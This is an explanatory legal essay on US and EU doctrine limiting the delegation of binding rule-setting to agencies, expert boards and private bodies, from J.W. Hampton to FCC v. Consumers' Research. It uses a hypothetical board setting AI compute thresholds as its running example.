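# Legal limits on delegating binding rule-setting to expert and private bodies

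## What delegation of rule-setting means and who can check it

Delegation means that a legislature or government agency gives someone else the power to make or apply binding rules. Modern governments rely on it, with legislatures passing laws in broad terms and leaving the figures, definitions and exceptions to an agency, an expert panel, an industry body or an organisation that writes technical standards. The practice is old, and in 1790 the US Congress let three officials grant patents for inventions they judged "sufficiently useful and important". Justice Brett Kavanaugh listed that statute among several early examples in his concurrence in the US Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

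The United States and the European Union both allow delegation within limits. American courts apply the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not give away its legislative power, along with narrower rules about private bodies and about appointing and removing officials. EU courts apply the Meroni doctrine, under which agencies may receive only clearly defined powers whose use a court can review. Hardly anyone in these disputes thinks that legislatures must write every detail themselves. Justice Antonin Scalia called the American debate one "not over a point of principle but over a question of degree", and in *Consumers' Research* even the dissenters agreed with the majority that Congress may leave an agency some discretion but not unlimited discretion.

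### Which rules bind

A statute is a law that the legislature passes. In American usage, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a power that a statute gives it. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that a valid regulation binds everyone, including judges, as firmly as an Act of Congress does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026).

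A regulation gets its binding force from a grant of authority by Congress, and the agency must follow the required procedure when making it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies work, an agency normally publishes its proposal, takes comments from anyone interested (typically for at least 30 days), and publishes a final text with its reasons and its replies to the comments. The rule usually takes effect after another 30 days. An agency may skip the comment stage when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A court can strike down the rule if the agency skips that stage without such a ground or exceeds the authority Congress granted.

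Agencies also publish guidance to explain how they interpret a rule or plan to enforce it. Regulations rest on authority from Congress and have legal effect, but guidance generally is not binding, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) explained.

A technical standard is a specification, often written by a committee of engineers, for how to build, measure or test something. The European Union (2024), in its law on standardisation, defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A standard on its own therefore binds nobody, but it gains legal weight when lawmakers use it. One way is incorporation by reference, which makes an outside document part of the law by citing it. Another is the EU's harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Standards matter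 to delegation because in both cases people outside government write something that can have much the same effect as law.

Advice has the least force of all, because a panel's recommendation has no legal effect until an official adopts it. But an official who accepts every recommendation has arguably handed over the decision, and litigants have fought hard over whether this should matter legally.

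### The institutions in Washington and Brussels

*Rational Nondelegation* (Yoo, 2025) opens by quoting Chief Justice John Marshall's 1825 summary of the American division of powers: "the legislature makes, the executive executes, and the judiciary construes the law". The legislature is Congress, which has two elected chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate. The President heads the executive. The federal courts, with the Supreme Court at the top, decide what the law means and whether it complies with the Constitution. Marshall knew that the division was not this strict, and added that a lawmaker "may commit something to the discretion of the other departments".

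Agencies depend on that "something". An agency is, roughly, any authority of the federal government other than Congress and the courts. Examples are the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone carriers among others, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Most agencies work under the President's direction, and a White House office reviews their significant rules before publication, partly to make sure that they match the President's policy. For some ninety years Congress could make certain agencies more independent of the President by allowing him to dismiss their heads only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court overturned the precedent behind that arrangement in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* (2026). The vote was 6–3,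 and the case concerned a trade commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed without cause, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). These agencies were called "independent" because of the limit on dismissal, so older descriptions of them are out of date on that point.

Congress can check an agency's rule by amending the underlying statute, repealing the rule, refusing to fund its enforcement, or overturning it through a fast-track procedure under the Congressional Review Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts can strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, infringed a constitutional right, or broke the required procedure.

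The EU divides these jobs differently. The European Commission, the main executive body, normally proposes a law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the national governments, then adopt it together. The European Council is a separate body of heads of state or government, which sets political direction and does not pass laws. The Court of Justice reviews whether the institutions have acted lawfully and interprets EU law when national courts ask. The EU also has more than 30 decentralised agencies, according to the European Union's *Set-up and location*. Each has its own legal personality and its own field, such as medicines, transport safety or the environment. The agencies pool technical expertise and help carry out policy.

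Under Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, a "regulation" is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. One that Parliament and the Council adopt jointly, such as the EU's AI Act, is much closer to an American statute than to the agency rules that Americans call regulations. A directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose the method. A decision is also binding, but only on its addressees if it names any. Recommendations and opinions are not binding.

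The closest EU equivalents of an American regulation are delegated acts and implementing acts, both typically adopted by the Commission. The Commission uses delegated acts to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. Implementing acts set uniform conditions for carrying a law out. EU agencies adopt neither, which is probably the largest practical difference between them and US federal agencies.

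### Why legislatures delegate and why constitutions resist

Congress usually delegates because agency staff have expertise that most of its members lack. The volume of detail is another reason. In 1935 the Supreme Court accepted that Congress has to cope with "complex conditions involving a host of details" that it cannot settle directly, though it struck down the delegation in that case.

Delegation also makes rules easier to revise. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to subsidise an "evolving level" of telecommunications services for people whom the market served badly. That year the agency was debating whether touch-tone telephones qualified, and in 2023 it announced support for Wi-Fi on school buses. To fund the subsidies, the FCC also sets the percentage of revenue that carriers must contribute each quarter. Congress would probably struggle to pass a new figure that often.

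The same history also supports the case against the scheme. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court judgment that upheld it, observed that the charge had risen from under 4% of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025. Gorsuch acknowledged that part of the rise came from shrinking revenue, but the sums the agency collected had also grown. He considers the charge a tax and argues that only elected representatives may decide which taxes the government collects and at what rates. Voters who dislike the figure can vote out a member of Congress but not the officials who calculated it.

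Kavanaugh answered that voters can hold the President responsible for the rules of agencies the President controls, so the complaint about unaccountable bureaucrats fits only agencies outside that control. This is fair as far as it goes, but presidential control replaces several hundred legislators, who must bargain in public, with one person who appoints the rule-writers. Someone who cares about where the Constitution places lawmaking will not think these equivalent. As a more modest remedy, Congress can write more precise statutes that leave the agency less to decide.

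Another objection to delegation is that it threatens liberty, and this objection would apply even if every rule-writer were elected. According to the National Constitution Center's *Interpretation & Debate*, the framers of the Constitution both wanted and feared a powerful legislature, and they divided it into two chambers partly for that reason. A bill that must pass both chambers is harder to enact, which protects the people it would restrict. An agency or board that can make law by itself does not face this obstacle. But the same obstacle also delays the repair of obsolete rules, so the argument from liberty conflicts with the argument from revision.

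When a private body receives the power to set rules, the main worry is self-interest. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution forbids the federal government to take anyone's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", which at its core is a guarantee of fair treatment. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that a statute violated due process by letting the largest coal producers and the mine workers agree on wages and hours that would bind smaller producers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the Court objected that businesses were regulating their own competitors, whereas a public official is presumed to be disinterested.

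Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* identifies two sources of American limits on delegation, separation of powers and due process. Under separation of powers, a challenger argues that Congress has given away its own job, and how fairly the recipient behaves is irrelevant. Under due process, the challenger argues that a rule-maker with a stake in the outcome has treated someone unfairly, which can be true even if Congress wrote its instructions carefully.

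### Four questions and a running example

Courts on both sides of the Atlantic have built up a large body of doctrine from these concerns. Most of it answers one of four questions about a delegation:

1. Who receives the power? It may be an agency, a single official, a private company or an international organisation, and the law does not treat them alike.
2. How much discretion comes with it? In the United States Congress must supply an "intelligible principle", meaning guidance that the agency has to follow. The Meroni doctrine keeps wide policy discretion away from EU agencies.
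3. Who can overrule the recipient? This takes in the power to approve, change or reject its decisions, and also the power to appoint and dismiss the people who make them.
4. How do courts review the result? Judges may defer to the recipient's reading of the law or decide for themselves what the law means.

There is a legal reason for keeping the questions apart. In *Consumers' Research*, a federal appeals court doubted both how much discretion Congress gave the FCC and how far the FCC relied on a private company for its calculations. Without ruling on either issue, it held that the combination was unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that two failed objections on different points do not add up to a valid one. Defects on the same point can add up, however. In 2010 the Court struck down an arrangement in which the President could not freely dismiss certain officials,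 who in turn could not freely dismiss an officer below them, even though it assumed that either restriction alone was lawful.

To illustrate all four questions, suppose that a legislature forbids companies to develop the most powerful AI models without a licence, and creates a board of experts to decide which models those are. The board might draw the line by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Or it might use a test result, such as a score for how much a model helps someone trying to build a biological weapon. Either line is an AI threshold, a level above which a legal duty applies, and the board is a threshold body, an institution with power to set or change that level. If the board lowered a compute threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, it would, without a vote in the legislature, extend the licence requirement to developers using little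 more than a tenth of the old amount.

Actual proposals come close to this. The campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator to license any training run above 10²⁵ operations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates to 23 July 2026, would write a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into the statute. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an Under Secretary of Commerce could then raise the figure by rule to target the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The bill would not require a licence to train a model, but it would require the very largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers. A public official would therefore control the number, while other organisations judged the safety measures. An earlier bill from Senators Josh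 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would make federal testing a condition of release for systems above a compute threshold.

LawAI, commenting on a draft policy report for California, warned that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete, and named gains in algorithmic efficiency as one cause. As developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations, a compute threshold fixed in statute misses models that the legislature meant to catch. Somebody has to keep updating the number, and the board in the example could be a federal agency, a committee that advises the European Commission, or a non-profit that AI developers pay for. Its members might serve at the President's pleasure or for fixed terms. Its figure might bind from the day of the vote, or only once an official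 with power to refuse has signed it.

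## How much guidance Congress must give

If the board of AI experts were a federal agency and Congress told it to choose a compute threshold without any indication of its purpose, a court might well strike down the statute. The statute would very probably survive if Congress added that the threshold must protect the public from models that help people build biological weapons, even though the board would still choose the number. That instruction would be the intelligible principle that the nondelegation doctrine requires.

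### What the test requires

The doctrine rests on Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. An importer relied on Article I in *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the President adjust import duties by up to half the statutory rate to equalise production costs at home and abroad. President Calvin Coolidge had used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. Chief Justice William Howard Taft answered that Congress does not give away legislative power if it lays down "an intelligible principle" that the recipient must follow, and that equalising costs was such a principle.

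Taft's reasoning depends on a distinction between making law and carrying it out. On this view, an official who works towards a goal that Congress set is carrying out the law, even when the work takes much judgment and produces binding rules. In 2001 Justice John Paul Stevens argued that agency rule-making plainly is legislative power, and that the Court should admit that Congress may delegate it within limits. Accepting his argument would probably not have changed the results of cases much.

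Taft did not explain how intelligible a principle has to be. The Court was more specific in *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC* (1946), where it said Congress must make clear the general policy, the public agency that is to apply it, and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The statute required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ensure that the corporate structures of utility groups did not "unfairly or inequitably" distribute voting power among investors, and the Court found this clear enough. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) repeats the test and adds an older check, whether the law gives courts and the public enough guidance to tell if the agency has followed it.

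Congress must also give more guidance when it delegates more power. The Court has said that Congress need give almost no guidance to an agency defining "country elevators", a type of grain store, but must give more when the agency's rules will affect the whole national economy. It is hard to say how much guidance a compute threshold would require, because it is a technical figure that would directly bind only a handful of developers, but many other businesses now depend on what those developers sell.

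### The two statutes that failed

The Court has struck down only two delegations to the executive for lack of guidance, both in 1935 and both in the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* concerned a provision that let the President ban interstate shipments of oil pumped in excess of state quotas. The Court struck it down because Congress had given the President no criterion for deciding whether or when to impose the ban, even though the subject was narrow and Congress had defined what he could forbid.

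*A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* concerned a far larger power. Trade groups could draft "codes of fair competition" for their own industries, and once the President approved a code, breaking it was a crime. Congress had given the President almost no guidance beyond general aims such as rehabilitating and expanding industry, and the Court called the resulting authority over the nation's trades "virtually unfettered". Justice Benjamin Cardozo had dissented alone in *Panama Refining* because he found enough guidance in the purposes declared at the start of the statute, but even he called the poultry code at issue in *Schechter* "delegation running riot".

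Courts might decide *Panama Refining* differently today, because they now look for guidance across the whole statute, much as Cardozo did. But the case is still a warning to anyone drafting a law on AI thresholds. Confining a board to a single number does not help if Congress never explains what the number is supposed to achieve.

Congress has seldom had to give agencies much guidance. In *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Florence Pan (2025) listed some of the instructions the Supreme Court has accepted since 1935. Agencies could license broadcasters as the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" required and set "just and reasonable" rates for natural gas.

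### Experts who choose a number

Several later cases involved officials who set limits, such as the price ceilings in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). To hold down wartime inflation, Congress had told a Price Administrator to set maximum prices that were "fair and equitable" and served the purposes of the statute. The Administrator had to give due consideration to prices in the first half of October 1941 and publish a statement of the considerations behind each ceiling. Meat dealers convicted of selling beef above the limit argued that this let the Administrator make the law. The Court disagreed, because a judge could compare the ceilings and the published reasons with what Congress had asked for. The war may have made the justices more lenient, but courts have continued to cite *Yakus* in peacetime.

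The United States Sentencing Commission is a closer match for a board of experts. Congress created it in 1984 with seven voting members, at least three of them federal judges. The Commission wrote guidelines that set a range of months in prison based on the offence and the offender's record, and at the time judges had to sentence within the range unless a case was unusual. Congress had specified the purposes of punishment, listed factors for the Commission to consider, and limited how wide each range could be. It still left much to the Commission, including how severely to punish one crime relative to another. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989) the Court upheld the arrangement by eight votes to one.

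Justice Antonin Scalia, the lone dissenter, objected that the Commission did nothing except make rules, not that Congress had given it too little guidance. He called delegation a question of degree and argued that judges are poorly placed to measure the degree. He accepted that officials who enforce a law must do some lawmaking to fill its gaps. But the Commission enforced nothing and decided no cases, which in his view made it "a sort of junior-varsity Congress". He predicted that Congress would be tempted to create more such bodies for questions it would rather avoid, and imagined a panel of doctors deciding when hospitals may withdraw life support.

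A board that only sets AI thresholds is exactly the kind of body Scalia objected to in his dissent. The dissent is not law, and no other justice joined it, but a cautious drafter could easily address his objection by having the agency that sets the threshold also issue the licences.

Anyone regulating toxic substances must decide how much risk is too much, and anyone setting AI thresholds would have to do the same. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the agency's policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Court set the new limit aside. Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that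 the agency first had to find that the existing exposure posed a significant risk, partly because its power might otherwise be so sweeping as to be unconstitutional.

The plurality used the nondelegation doctrine to choose a narrower reading of the statute and left the statute standing. Justice William Rehnquist would have struck down the provision. Congress had told the agency to protect workers "to the extent feasible", and Rehnquist thought this phrase concealed Congress's failure to decide how to weigh lives against money. No other justice joined his opinion. His complaint is still a good one, since legislators often adopt a vague phrase because they cannot agree on how much protection to require.

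*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) is probably the most useful precedent for a threshold body. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-quality limits that are "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 EPA tightened the limits for ozone and fine particles, neither of which has a known level below which it harms nobody. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reasoned that EPA could therefore justify any limit from zero up to the level of a lethal smog, because it could always say that a stricter limit would prevent more harm and a looser one less. The court left the statute in place and sent the matter back so that EPA could adopt its own principle to limit its discretion.

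The Supreme Court reversed on both points. Scalia, now writing for the Court, read "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary, and held that Congress need not supply a formula for how much harm is too much. He found the idea of EPA curing the delegation by limiting itself "internally contradictory". If Congress has handed over legislative power, an agency that decides which part of it to use is already legislating, and it can change its mind next year, so the principle has to come from Congress. A threshold body that published a rigorous method for choosing its figure might do better in a challenge to the figure, but the method could not make up for the lack of a principle in the statute.

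### Why "sufficient" was enough for the Universal Service Fund

The Court returned to these questions in 2025, in a case about telephone subsidies. Since 1934 the FCC has been responsible for making telephone service available to all Americans at reasonable charges. For decades regulators did this by setting prices so that city callers subsidised rural ones and businesses subsidised households. In 1996 Congress opened local telephone service to competition, which made these hidden subsidies hard to sustain, so it replaced them with explicit payments. Every interstate carrier must pay into the Universal Service Fund, which supports service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries, and rural health care.

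According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the FCC divides the Fund's projected expenses for the coming quarter by the projected revenue of all contributing carriers. The result, called the contribution factor, is the share of its revenue that each carrier owes. For the first quarter of 2022 it was 25.2%, so a carrier that expected $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million. A private company prepares the projections for the FCC's approval. Congress told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for universal service, but did not set the factor or a maximum.

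Consumers' Research, a non-profit, asked the FCC to set the factor at zero and went to court when it did not. It argued that "sufficient" set a minimum for the charge but no maximum. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a six-to-three majority, replied that it set both. If someone asks a friend to order sufficient food for five people, she reasoned, ordering 500 boxes of pizza would not follow the instructions. Scalia had read "requisite" the same way in the air-quality case.

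A ceiling of this kind constrains an agency only if the purpose of the spending is also limited, as Kagan acknowledged. If the FCC could define universal service however it liked, it could justify any sum as sufficient. Kagan therefore examined the limits on what the FCC may fund. Congress had named the beneficiaries. It had also directed the FCC to consider whether a service is essential to education, health or safety and whether a substantial majority of households already subscribe to it, and to base its policies on affordable rates. The majority read these as conditions that a service must meet. It accepted the instruction that universal service should be "evolving" because Congress had fixed the criteria and let only the services change. Drafters of AI legislation will find this encouraging, since a compute threshold also has to change with the technology.

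The Court ruled for the FCC but read its powers narrowly. In 1997 the FCC had announced that it must consider all of the statutory criteria but that a service need not meet each one. Before the Supreme Court, the government's lawyer accepted that a service must meet every criterion, and the majority adopted that reading. Justice Neil Gorsuch complained in dissent that the Court had rewritten the statute to save it. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), describes narrow reading as Kagan's preferred way of avoiding nondelegation problems. It suggests that challengers may find five votes more easily by arguing about what a statute means than by attacking its validity. An expert body could win such a case and still end up with less power than it thought it had. The majority also declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional"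 services for schools, libraries and health care providers, because nobody had challenged them specifically.

Consumers' Research and Gorsuch considered the charge a tax and argued that Congress may not let an agency impose one without setting a rate or at least a numerical cap. Gorsuch found no case in which the Court had let an agency impose a domestic tax at a rate Congress had not set. Kagan answered that the Court had twice refused to make a special rule for taxes, in *Hampton* and in 1989. She added that such a rule would endanger the laws that finance the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators, because those laws also set no rate or cap.

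Kagan's other answer, which applies beyond taxes, is that a numerical cap can fail to restrain an agency, while a purpose stated in words may restrain it quite tightly. A law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, for example, would restrain nobody. Gorsuch replied that even an absurd cap would do some good, because members of Congress would have to defend it to their voters and so would never enact it. This is a decent point about accountability, but it doesn't show that a purpose stated in words fails to guide an agency.

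The two sides also disagreed about whether the statute's wording had limited the Fund's spending. Gorsuch pointed out that spending had grown from about $2.29 billion in 1998 to $8.59 billion in 2024, nearly doubling after inflation. Kagan started from 1999, when all of the programmes were running, and compared that year's inflation-adjusted charges of $7.4 billion with $8.4 billion in 2024. Her starting year seems fairer for judging how the FCC behaved once the scheme was in place, though Gorsuch is right that the FCC decided the programmes' initial size.

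### Gorsuch's alternative

The 2025 dissent mostly applied the existing test, but Gorsuch had set out a different one in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). That case concerned a 2006 law that created a national registration scheme for sex offenders. Congress left the Attorney General to specify how the scheme applied to the roughly half a million people convicted before the law was enacted. Four justices upheld the provision by reading it to require registration as soon as feasible. Gorsuch thought it let the Attorney General write a criminal code for those people as he saw fit.

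Gorsuch argues from the original meaning of the Constitution. He takes legislative power to be the power to make general rules for the future conduct of private people. The Constitution gives that power to Congress and protects the public by making it hard to use. Congress therefore cannot waive this arrangement, just as a trustee may not give away trust property to avoid the work of managing it.

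Gorsuch then allows for three things that Congress may properly do:

1. Once Congress has made the policy decisions, it may leave others to "fill up the details". The phrase goes back to Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion of 1825 in a case about court procedure.
2. Congress may write a rule and make its application depend on a fact that the executive is to find. In 1813 the Court upheld a trade restriction that came into force if the President declared that Britain or France was still interfering with American shipping.
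3. Congress may give the other branches tasks that are not legislative at all, especially where the President already has constitutional authority, as in foreign affairs.

On this account, Taft's "intelligible principle" only summarized these older limits, and later judges mistook it for a looser test. Gorsuch would ask whether Congress itself made the policy judgments, and whether it stated the facts the executive must consider and the criteria for weighing them.

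The historical reply is that early Congresses did not act as if they believed this. Kavanaugh's list of early delegations includes much more than the patent statute of 1790. The President could impose embargoes whenever "the public safety shall so require", and traders with Indian tribes needed a licence and had to obey whatever rules the President prescribed. Gorsuch answered that embargoes touched on foreign affairs and that patents, pensions and post roads were not traditionally legislative matters. His answer left out the traders, who were private people subject to presidential rules, though one could say dealings with the tribes were a kind of foreign affairs too.

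Scholars disagree about the same record. Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley, in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), argued that the founders had no nondelegation doctrine of this sort. Nicholas Parrillo, in *A Critical Assessment of the Originalist Case Against Administrative Regulatory Power* (2021), pointed to a federal property tax of 1798, under which officials could revise valuations as seemed "just and equitable". Gorsuch has replied that Congress capped the tax's total yield at $2 million. Ilan Wurman, in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021), argued that the founders did recognise a limit. Neither side's evidence seems strong enough to settle what judges should do now, and a doctrine that would unsettle so many statutes ought to have better support.

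The practical reply is that policy and detail are hard to separate. An ozone limit of 0.08 parts per million looks like a detail next to the decision to protect public health. It looks like policy to a factory owner who must close the plant to meet it, or to someone with asthma who would have breathed more easily at 0.07. Gorsuch's questions do not settle which it is, and judges who had to decide would often be making policy themselves. Kagan warned in *Gundy* that if the registration law was invalid, "most of Government is unconstitutional". Kavanaugh suggested that the intelligible principle test may have lasted because nobody can agree on a workable replacement. The law professor Dan Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees that broad delegations over emergencies and national security invite abuse, but rejects the proposed remedy.

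Gorsuch is more persuasive when he objects to using familiar phrases in new contexts. "Just and reasonable" has a settled meaning for the prices of a monopoly utility because courts have long applied it to them. Congress could not sensibly use the same words to let the Secretary of Education tax university endowments. Few phrases in AI law have such a history. If Congress told a board to license models that pose "unreasonable risk", judges would have to find the meaning elsewhere in the statute, so Congress would be wise to include it there.

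Under Gorsuch's test, a body that sets thresholds would be safest from legal challenge if its work resembled fact-finding. Congress could require a licence for any model that gives a novice effective help with a biological weapon, and let the body test which models do. The body would be much more vulnerable if Congress let it decide which dangers justify a licence.

For now, Gorsuch's test lacks a majority on the Court. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas joined him in *Gundy*. Justice Samuel Alito voted to uphold the law but was willing to reconsider the doctrine, and Kavanaugh, who had taken no part, later wrote that Gorsuch's analysis might deserve further consideration. That made five possible votes. The Court had a chance to reconsider the doctrine in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Consumers' Research challenged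 the intelligible principle test itself, arguing that under the original understanding Congress may not announce vague aspirations and leave an agency to write the rules. But Roberts and Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion, and only Thomas and Alito joined the dissent.

### The hydrofluorocarbon case

Challengers soon tried again with a statute that seemed to offer even less guidance. Hydrofluorocarbons, the chemicals that cool refrigerators and air conditioners, are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2020 Congress ordered an 85% cut in their production and consumption by 2036. It prescribed a formula for the baseline and a schedule of caps, which fall from 90% of the baseline to 60% in 2024. Nobody may produce or import the chemicals without an allowance, and Congress left EPA to decide who gets allowances.

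EPA chose to allocate allowances by past market share. It averaged each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, then divided the available allowances in proportion to those averages. A company with 2% of the total received 2% of the allowances. When EPA renewed the method for 2024 to 2028, it again left out the years after 2019, partly because the pandemic had distorted them. The choice of years was worth a good deal of money, because a company that had grown more recently would have received more allowances with later data.

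Choice Refrigerants, a small business in Georgia, argued that Congress had given EPA no principle for this decision. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in August 2025. Pan wrote that the statute "easily passes muster" because its text, structure and history showed that Congress meant EPA to copy the Clean Air Act programmes that had phased out earlier refrigerants.

Choice Refrigerants' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, focused on that reasoning. Congress had given priority to certain essential uses, which account for about 2% of allowances. For the other 98%, the company argued, Congress had not even told EPA to be fair or to act in the public interest. The company said the D.C. Circuit had taken the missing principle from a provision of the Clean Air Act that the 2020 Act never mentions, although the 2020 Act expressly incorporates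 other parts of that law. It argued that if an agency cannot fix a faulty statute, a court cannot either. A court has a better claim to do so, because its job is to say what Congress meant, while an agency that limits itself is only promising restraint. But that defence works only if Congress did mean to set the limit the court found, and the evidence for that was weaker here than in the telephone case, where the criteria were at least in the statute. The company asked the Court to adopt a new test if the law passed the existing one.

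The company's position seemed consistent with President Trump's approach to agencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power*, but the administration's lawyers defended the statute. On 22 June 2026 the justices refused to hear the case and gave no reasons (Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). Such a refusal sets no precedent and does not mean the justices agreed with the D.C. Circuit. Mark Chenoweth, president of the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented the company, called the current doctrine "broken, possibly beyond repair". EPA's method stays in force through 2028. The cap then drops from 60% of the baseline to 30%, and EPA must again decide who gets the remaining allowances.

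## When a private body may take part in making or enforcing rules

If Congress gave an industry association the power to set AI thresholds, a court would ask whether a public agency controlled the association, as well as whether the statute contained an intelligible principle. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may use government power only under the authority of a public agency. Congress still turns to private bodies fairly often, partly because they know their industries well and partly because it can make the industries pay for them.

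### Coal producers and tobacco growers

*Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) is the leading case against private rule-making. In 1935 Congress tried to stop coal companies from undercutting one another at the miners' expense. The law let producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum hours with representatives of more than half the miners. Minimum wages worked in much the same way, district by district. The terms needed no official's approval and bound every producer that had accepted the industry's code, including small ones that had taken no part in the talks. Companies could stay outside the code, but the law taxed coal at 15% and refunded nine-tenths of the tax only to companies that joined.

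Justice George Sutherland, writing for the majority, made two objections in a single paragraph. He thought that producing coal was a private activity but regulating its production was "necessarily a governmental function", so Congress could not hand that regulation to one group of producers. He also thought these producers were unfit to regulate because their interests were often opposed to those of the smaller firms they were binding. For example, a company with rich seams and modern machinery could agree to wages that would ruin a competitor.

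Either objection can apply without the other. A non-profit whose directors had no stake in any AI company would not be regulating its competitors, but it would still be a private body making law. If a federal board were full of AI executives, developers outside the big companies could fairly complain that competitors were judging them, even though the board was public. Sutherland didn't need to separate the two objections because both applied to the coal law. He based his conclusion on due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair treatment, and this has left later judges unsure whether the doctrine is about fairness, the separation of powers, or both.

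Three years later, in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court let private people decide whether a federal rule would apply to them. The Secretary of Agriculture could require federal inspectors to grade all the tobacco at an auction market before sale, but only if two-thirds of the growers who voted in a referendum agreed. The growers could accept or refuse inspection but could not change the rule. Warehouse owners and auctioneers in North Carolina argued that the growers were exercising legislative power. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes answered that Congress had made the regulation itself and had merely restricted when it would operate.

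This precedent is surprisingly permissive, because nobody in the government could overrule growers who voted no. Read literally, it would let Congress make a new AI threshold conditional on a vote of AI developers. That would be foolish policy, and a court might well distinguish the cases because the growers were voting on a service meant to protect them from unfair buyers, while the developers would be voting on a limit to their own conduct.

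Congress had meanwhile replaced the coal law. The new law still controlled prices but not wages and hours, and it gave producers a smaller role. Regional boards of producers could propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could "approve, disapprove, or modify" them. The Court upheld this scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). In a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it said the boards "function[ed] subordinately" to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over them.

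Courts have built their test on that passage. A private body is subordinate if a public agency has the power to approve, change or reject its decisions, and a subordinate body may take part in government work. The producers on the coal boards were no less self-interested than those of 1935, and they could still propose a price that suited them and hurt a rival. The Court accepted this because a disinterested commission would decide whether the price became law. Public control therefore largely met both of Sutherland's objections.

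### The administrator of the telephone fund

In *Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied the test to the private non-profit company that prepares the Universal Service Fund's projections for the FCC. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion found the company "broadly subordinate" to the FCC. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) later grouped the reasons into four. First, the FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. Second, the company makes no policy and is "just doing arithmetic". Third, it must follow the FCC's directions in everything it does. Fourth, the FCC can decide afresh any matter the company has decided.

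Consumers' Research objected that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The objection had some merit, since under the FCC's own rules the figures count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. Kagan thought it enough that the company's recommendations have no effect until the agency agrees to them, however readily it does so. Legally, the agency must have the power to refuse, but it need not show that it uses that power often.

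Kagan's rule has practical advantages. If the outcome of a case depended on how closely officials had examined a recommendation, judges would have to investigate the work of every agency that takes advice, and an agency with good advisers would look suspect for agreeing with them. But the power to refuse a recommendation is of little use to an agency that cannot tell when it should. Officials who lack the staff and computers to test AI models would find it hard to reject a threshold proposed by companies that have both. The private nondelegation doctrine does not protect against this. Ordinary judicial review protects better, because it requires the agency to give its own reasons for the rule and answer the comments on it.

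It is also unclear how much weight Kagan put on the arithmetic. Proposing the level at which an AI model becomes dangerous takes far more judgment than adding up carriers' revenue forecasts under detailed instructions. Advocates for a private threshold body would therefore do better to rely on *Adkins*, because setting a fair minimum price for coal also takes judgment and the Court let the producers propose one.

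Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately to doubt that the private nondelegation doctrine is an independent rule. She found nothing in the Constitution's text that bars every delegation to a private party, and she cited recent scholarship that finds little support for such a bar in history or precedent. *Carter Coal* supports her view because Sutherland relied on the Due Process Clause, which requires fair treatment whether or not there is a special rule for private bodies. If she is right, a challenger would have to show unfairness or rely on another part of the Constitution, such as the rules on appointing officers. Delegation to a private panel of disinterested experts might then be easier to defend than it is now.

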